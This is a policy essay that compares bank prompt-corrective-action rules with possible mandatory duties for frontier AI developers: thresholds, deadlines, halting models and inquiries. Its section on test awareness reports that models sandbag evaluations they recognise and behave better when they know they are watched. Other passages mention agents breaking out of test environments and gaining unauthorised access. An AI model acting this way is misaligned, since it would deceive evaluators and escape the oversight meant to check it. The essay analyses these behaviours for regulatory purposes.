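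Mehta expects developers to game the metrics, as banks have gamed risk weights. Basel III now stops a bank's own estimate of its risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of the standard calculation. Mehta's equivalent for AI is a standard table for rating a system's autonomy and reach. Developers would disclose their own ECAR beside the standard one, and outside auditors could check both figures, with penalties for serious misreporting.

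These defenses do not address two weaknesses in the formula. If *C* counts only operations, an equally capable model trained with a tenth as many operations would score a tenth as much. Correcting for better training methods would require another estimate. Because *A* is relative, a model's score can also fall when other models advance. If the industry's most autonomous system became twice as autonomous, Model X's cautious ECAR would drop to 3.2 × 10^25, out of the top tier, even though Model X had not changed. Mehta considers this rescaling suited to monitoring the whole sector, but it is a drawback in a trigger meant to catch dangerous models.

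The paper proposes its metrics without testing them, and the thresholds and weights are illustrative. Mehta acknowledges that the banking analogy fails in places, because capability figures can't be checked the way an auditor checks that a bank's accounts add up, and because investors do not continually reprice a developer's risk as they do a listed bank's. Mehta also raises the objection that ratios and tiers might give false assurance, and answers that pilot exercises should test the metrics before anyone relies on them.

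### When a model recognizes a test

Overstated bank capital usually starts with a person who chooses an optimistic estimate. AI models, unlike loans, sometimes behave differently when they are examined. Mehta cites experiments from 2024 in which models deliberately did worse on evaluations they recognized, a behavior called sandbagging. A developer could therefore report every result honestly and still understate what its model can do.

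More recent evidence suggests that the problem is growing. In Anthropic's 2026 audits of four models, the best-behaved model, Claude Fable 5.2, also showed the most awareness that it was being evaluated, 机器之心 reported. It may therefore have scored well partly because it recognized the test. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase as perplexity falls. Test awareness matters for triggers because duties are less likely to apply when a model does poorly on a capability test or well on a behavior test.

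Bank examiners correct a bank's reported capital by checking loan files against the accounts. Evaluators could likewise compare a model's test results with its behavior in ordinary use, or examine its internal activity, but developers control the access that both require. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to keep the information from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but outsiders could not check much of its reasoning, just as they cannot check a CAMELS rating.

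### Can anyone see a crossing coming?

AI capability can change a great deal between quarterly reports. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. On the Call Report schedule, a published figure can be four months old before the next one replaces it. At the estimated rate, a horizon of 27 hours, the longest METR has measured for a public model, would grow to about 58 hours in that time. A Massachusetts proposal would require independent risk assessments every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Naam's figures suggest slower growth in practical work, but testing on a calendar schedule alone still looks inadequate. Developers could also test at fixed points in training and before each new internal use.

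AI developers are better placed than banks to predict when they will cross a threshold. A bank's capital falls through losses, which the bank may not discover for months. An AI system's capability rises largely because its developer decides to train a larger model, extend reinforcement learning or give an agent more tools, and the developer knows these plans in advance. The EU's AI Act makes use of this knowledge by requiring developers to give notice within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold.

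Predicting what the new model will be able to do is harder. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. OpenAI's best unreleased model scored 0.732 in November. At the old pace, OpenAI would need about a year and a half to reach 0.70, the level at which Pachocki expects new capabilities, but at the new pace it would need two and a half months. Capability forecasts have the same problem. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this was much too low.

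A developer's control over its models makes it easier to foresee when one will cross a threshold, but it also lets the developer stop just short of the threshold or postpone a test. Regulators would see little of this if they measured only released models. In November 2026, Anthropic was already using its strongest internal model, which scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for its best public model.

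## What would mandatory steps for AI developers have to specify?

Section 38 imposes duties on both the bank and its regulator. An undercapitalized bank has to stop paying dividends whether or not an official tells it to. Its regulator has to rule on the bank's plan to restore its capital and, once the bank reaches the lowest tier, close it or justify an alternative in writing. A law for AI developers would need both kinds of duty, because if it bound only the developers, officials could still choose not to enforce it.

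| Part of the banking law | Possible counterpart for AI | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic limits on dividends and growth | Automatic limits on a model's use, training and access | Some repairs need more training |
| Capital restoration plan | Plan to add safeguards by set dates | No agreed test of a good enough safeguard |
| Exceptions that the FDIC must also approve | Exceptions that a second agency must also approve | No agency's own money is at stake |
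| Receivership | Withdrawal of the model | No ready successor |
| Material loss review | Public inquiry into the regulator and the developer | No fund whose losses set it off |

### Automatic limits and deadlines

Suppose a law sets a warning threshold that a model reaches when it breaks out of a standard isolated test environment in 10% of attempts. On March 2, a developer finds that a model it uses for internal research breaks out in 12% of attempts. A faster version of the PCA timetable might look like this.

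| Date | Step | Who must act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2 | Automatic limits begin | Developer |
| March 5 | Report of the result is due | Developer |
| March 16 | Plan is due | Developer |
| March 30 | Decision on the plan is due | Regulator |
| May 1 | Order to withdraw the model, unless the plan has worked or a second agency agrees to an alternative | Regulator |
| May 31 | Any alternative lapses unless both agencies renew it | Both agencies |

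The first limits could copy the rule that stops an undercapitalized bank from growing. If the developer ran the model on an average of 20,000 chips in February, it could not average more in March. It also could not train the model further or connect it to new systems. PCA allows growth that fits an accepted plan, and an AI law would need a similar allowance because the repair might involve retraining. These limits would do the developer fairly little harm if the alarm proved false, since it could go on using the model as before. They would not be enough if that use was already dangerous, so the law would have to stop that use at a higher threshold.

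PCA's deadlines would be too long for AI. A bank generally has 45 days to file its plan, and the regulator has 60 days to review it. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, and those 105 days are almost as long. But shorter deadlines give officials less time to understand a technical problem, and a hurried regulator may approve a weak plan. Limits that start automatically ease this conflict because the developer cannot expand the model's use while it waits for a decision.

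### The plan to fix the problem

A bank's plan must be realistic, likely to succeed and not add much risk. These conditions make sense for AI too, but they are harder to apply. A regulation sets the number for adequate capital, whereas a developer's plan would have to state in advance what result would count as success. In the example, this might be a breakout rate below 2% in tests that outside evaluators design and the developer has not seen.

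The parent company's guarantee has no obvious equivalent for AI developers. It works in banking because the bank lacks money and its parent can provide it. A payment doesn't make a model safe, and some leading developers have no parent company. A law could instead make a developer post a sum that it would lose if it broke its plan. Its investors would then have a reason to insist on compliance, though the sum would have to be very large to matter to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

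A bank that files no acceptable plan faces the rules for the next tier down, even if its capital has not changed. This feature transfers easily to AI, where a developer that skipped a required test could face the same limits as one whose model crossed the threshold. Otherwise, skipping the test would be the easiest way to avoid the duties.

### Who could grant an exception

The U.S. Code requires officials to judge any alternative to closing a bank by the insurance fund's long-term loss, which gives them something to calculate. The FDIC also has to agree, and it has reason to be skeptical because its fund pays if delaying closure goes wrong.

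No agency has a comparable stake in AI. The second signature could come from whichever agency would have to deal with the harm, such as a public health agency for biological risks or a cybersecurity agency for hacking. An agency that wanted to use the model would be a poor choice. The law would also need a purpose narrow enough to rule out some excuses for delay, and the most important question is whether competition would be a valid excuse. In 2025 OpenAI's safety framework reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If a law contained the same exception, one careless developer could free all the others from their duties.

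### Halting a model

Closing a bank harms its owners much more than its customers, whose insured deposits usually stay available. Users of a halted AI model have no such assurance. If a hospital has built its record-keeping around one model, a rival's model may make different mistakes, or the rival may have no spare chips. The closest equivalent to selling a failed bank would be to move users to the developer's previous model, which could run on the same chips. Suppose the halted model completes 100 million tasks a day and the older one can complete 80% of them. Users would lose 20 million tasks a day, but the regulator could know this beforehand if the law required developers to rehearse the switch. The FDIC similarly plans a bank's resolution while the bank is still open.

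Halting is much easier before release, because no customers depend on a model that its developer has used only for its own research. If hundreds of millions of people used the model, officials would face the kind of pressure that led them to rescue Citigroup. A duty to halt is therefore most credible when it applies to internal models.

The law would also have to specify what happens to the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. A receiver sells a failed bank's assets to recover money. Selling a dangerous model's weights would pass the danger to the buyer, so the remaining options are to leave them with the developer, give them to a custodian or destroy them. None of these helps if the developer has already published the weights or a thief has copied them.

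A solvent bank in a run can also borrow from the central bank, but no loan to an AI developer can undo a cyberattack or an epidemic. A bank may still have some capital left when it reaches the 2% threshold, but a dangerous model has no equivalent cushion, so the final step would have to come well before serious harm.

### The inquiry afterwards

When a bank failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, section 38 requires a material loss review. The inspector general of the bank's federal regulator, an official who investigates the agency from within, must complete the review within six months after the loss becomes apparent. It must explain why the bank's problems led to the loss, assess how the regulator supervised the bank and used PCA, and recommend ways to prevent another such loss.

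Two further provisions make the review hard to conceal. GAO receives a copy and must review the findings, and any member of Congress can get one on request. If a member of the public requests the report, the agency cannot remove its internal deliberations or bank examination results, though it can withhold trade secrets and customers' names. Inspectors general also list the smaller losses twice a year and say whether any has unusual features that deserve a full review. Much of what is known about IndyMac's backdated capital comes from this kind of work.

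An AI law could name the events that trigger an investigation, such as a model entering an outside system without permission, since it could not use a loss to a fund. It could also require a twice-yearly list of near misses. The investigators would need stronger powers than bank inspectors do, because the FDIC controls a failed bank's records, while an AI developer would still be in business and would hold the logs. The exemption for trade secrets might also cover most of the interesting evidence.

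Inquiries into AI incidents so far have depended on cooperation. METR published a *Brief independent investigation* (2026) of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, but METR has no legal power to demand a developer's records, and it was not reviewing a regulator. A material loss review, by contrast, assesses whether officials did their job, which matters most if the law is meant to stop them from delaying.

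### What developers have promised

Developers already publish frameworks that set warning thresholds and match safeguards to a model's capabilities. From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if a model's capabilities outran its safeguards. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026. The new version relies on published safety goals and regular risk reports, and it separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it judged both that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

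Its reasoning was that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. The argument is serious, but it also reflects the time-consistency problem that Mailath and Mester described in bank closures. A developer can easily promise to stop while the threshold is far away, then revise the promise when stopping becomes expensive.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says that a central system can now halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The pause is good evidence that a leading developer can survive halting its main work for eleven days, but weaker evidence about what would happen if the problem took six months to fix. OpenAI also decided for itself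 when to resume.

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups sent the Senate a letter about commitments of this kind (ARI 2026). They argued that when transparency is voluntary, companies disclose only what they choose to. They asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

### What governments must do and may do

The laws in force put duties on developers but leave regulators free to choose their response. AEI describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. The attorney general may sue a developer that breaks the law, but a report of a serious incident does not oblige any official to restrict the model. *Trust but Verify*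 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. Under the AI Act, the Commission "may" use these powers but does not have to. It may also make a provider's own commitments binding. This is the nearest thing in current law to a bank's capital restoration plan, but the Commission has no deadline for requesting commitments.

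On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, because their agents had broken out of test environments. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption leaves the Commission without authority over such testing. If they are right, the EU's powers begin at about the point when a model becomes difficult to halt.

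The White House has set up a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each of the three main proposals before Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

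| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What the developer must do | What the regulator must or may do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish a framework and report incidents | May sue |
| EU AI Act | In force | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report incidents | May evaluate, restrict and fine |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Undergo independent evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | May block a dangerous model |
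| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | May approve or refuse, and release waits until it approves |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Meet safety standards set by the government | May block a release or order an emergency halt |

As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would set requirements according to the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). PCA moves a bank to a lower tier as its condition worsens, but a large developer would stay in the same tier under the bill whether its latest model was harmless or dangerous.

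The MONITOR Act comes closest to an automatic limit, because a developer cannot release a model until the regulator approves it. Regulatory delay would therefore keep a model off the market, whereas in the 1980s it let failing banks stay open. This would protect the public but also hold back safe models. Approval before release does not by itself address a model that becomes dangerous later, when users find new uses for it, and officials under pressure can still approve a model they have doubts about.

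The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, with government evaluators inside the companies testing models before both internal and external use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, could require a developer to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep humans overseeing its research. The sponsors also promise civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

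Hashim and colleagues see time as the draft's biggest problem, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. At the pace Kinniment and colleagues estimated, time horizons would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. The emergency power would take effect almost at once, but the government would have to decide to use it. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a "kill switch" for rogue models, which would also make a halt possible without requiring anyone to order one.

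Developers are trying to influence the result. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. Banks had more success against section 39, whose numerical standards Congress dropped within three years.

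### Should the duties attach to the firm or the model?

PCA places whole banks in tiers, rather than individual loans, because a loss on any of a bank's loans reduces the same capital. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that AI law should likewise cover companies rather than models. As an illustration, it suggests covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plans to this year.

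They argue, in part, that it is unclear where one model ends and another begins. Developers fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to other software, so lawmakers who regulate each "new model" have to define when a changed model becomes new. If they set a threshold based on training compute, they have to decide whether to count failed training runs or the computing used to generate training data. Companies could exploit any of these definitions to stay just below the threshold.

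Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer with a highly capable agent that has no knowledge of how to make biological weapons and a weaker model that has this knowledge. Each might pass its own test, even though the two are dangerous together.

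Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to a spending threshold. The first is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labor law already treat companies under common control as one, and with so few frontier developers such a split would be easy to spot. The second is that if dangerous capabilities become cheap, small companies will have them too, and the threshold will miss those companies. They accept this and say they have no very good answer, though they think the largest developers would still need special rules.

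Their most important warning for a PCA-like scheme is that triggers based on dangerous properties give developers a reason not to look for those properties, since finding one brings new duties. Compulsory tests at regular intervals would reduce this problem, especially if missing a test counted as crossing the threshold. They would not remove it, because a developer could still run the required tests without trying hard to find the model's full abilities.

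It is probably best to define coverage by company and tighten the duties based on test results. Reporting, security and the remedial plan would apply to the whole company. The limits on use would apply to the model that crossed the threshold and anything the developer derived from it. Stopping all of a company's models would be hard to justify when only one is dangerous, and a regulator with no milder option might choose to do nothing.

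### The case for leaving it to supervisors

Banks had published accounts for generations before Congress wrote PCA, but AI has no agreed measure of risk. Peter Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025) therefore proposes supervision closer to bank examination. Under this proposal, supervisors could demand almost any information from a developer and forbid, delay, change or reverse a model's deployment.

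A team assigned to supervise one company continuously would be harder to prepare for than a fixed test, because developers can't prepare for every question a supervisor might ask. Most safety testing now concentrates on releases, but a resident team could also notice problems in internal use between them. Such teams would be affordable, since only a handful of American companies develop frontier AI. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working solely on each of the eight most important American banking groups.

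*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar position through a different argument. It recommends starting with broad principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, under close oversight, and moving toward specific rules as knowledge improves, because detailed rules written too early could go out of date or encourage box-ticking. This advice assumes, among other things, that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The paper acknowledges that anyone who rejects its assumptions may prefer more rules.

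The history of forbearance supports using most of this to find problems, but not relying on it to make officials act. SVB's dedicated supervisory team found serious faults more than a year before the bank failed, yet supervisors never took enforcement action over them. In 1991, GAO had found the same pattern of early warnings and late action.

An AI supervisor might find it even harder to act. The companies would be few, rich and important to the government, and the supervisor would depend on their staff to explain the technology. Wills suggests moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years, making them wait several years before working for a company they supervised, and examining the same issue at several companies at once. These measures should make supervisors less sympathetic to the companies, but they do little to get an honest official to act if that official expects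 to be blamed for halting a valuable model and not for waiting another month.

Section 38 combines rules with judgment. Its steps are a minimum, and regulators may do more. It fixes the date by which someone must decide on a bank's plan but leaves the plan's content largely to judgment. An AI law could likewise use broad principles for what counts as a safeguard and firm rules for deadlines, signatures and written reasons. For dangers that no test has measured, the public would still depend on supervisors' willingness to act.

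### Agreements between states

A bank regulator who breaks section 38 answers to inspectors general, Congress and the courts. If two governments agreed to halt any model that crossed a threshold, they would answer to no higher authority. Each would have to act against its own developers, which it may regard as a source of wealth and military strength, and each would be the first to judge whether its developers' models had crossed the threshold.

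A country that halted alone would also lose ground to its rival. If its developers stopped for 90 days while the rival's continued at the pace Kinniment and colleagues estimated, the time horizons of the rival's models would grow about 1.8-fold. A government that expected its rival to cheat would therefore have a strong reason to delay its own halt.

Banking offers a partial model in the Basel Committee, whose members are central banks and regulators from 28 jurisdictions. The committee agrees on minimum capital standards that have no legal force themselves, so each jurisdiction writes them into its own law and enforces them on its own banks. Reviewers from other members then compare each jurisdiction's rules with the standards and publish a grade. A poor grade can embarrass a jurisdiction, but the committee cannot make it change its rules. In 2014, reviewers graded the European Union's version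 of Basel III "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades.

Restricting access to markets would add some pressure to comply. Another part of the 1991 Act generally requires a foreign bank that wants to open an American branch to show that its home regulator supervises the whole group. Governments could similarly refuse models from countries that did not apply the agreed thresholds. A refusal would matter to a company that wanted foreign customers, but much less to one developing a model for its own research or for its country's armed forces.

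The Basel standards mainly harmonize how much capital banks need, and leave countries to decide how firmly regulators must respond when capital falls. An AI agreement that copied only this approach could produce common tests without a shared duty to act on the results. To create that duty, governments would also have to promise to pass laws binding their own regulators, so that domestic courts and legislatures could hold officials to the deadlines for acting.

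Countries could reduce the disadvantage of halting by agreeing that when a developer in one country crossed a threshold, all of them would temporarily limit comparable models. Each country would then need to trust the others' reports. Basel reviewers can read a country's published regulations, but inspectors checking an AI halt would need access to laboratories and data centers that governments may want to keep secret.
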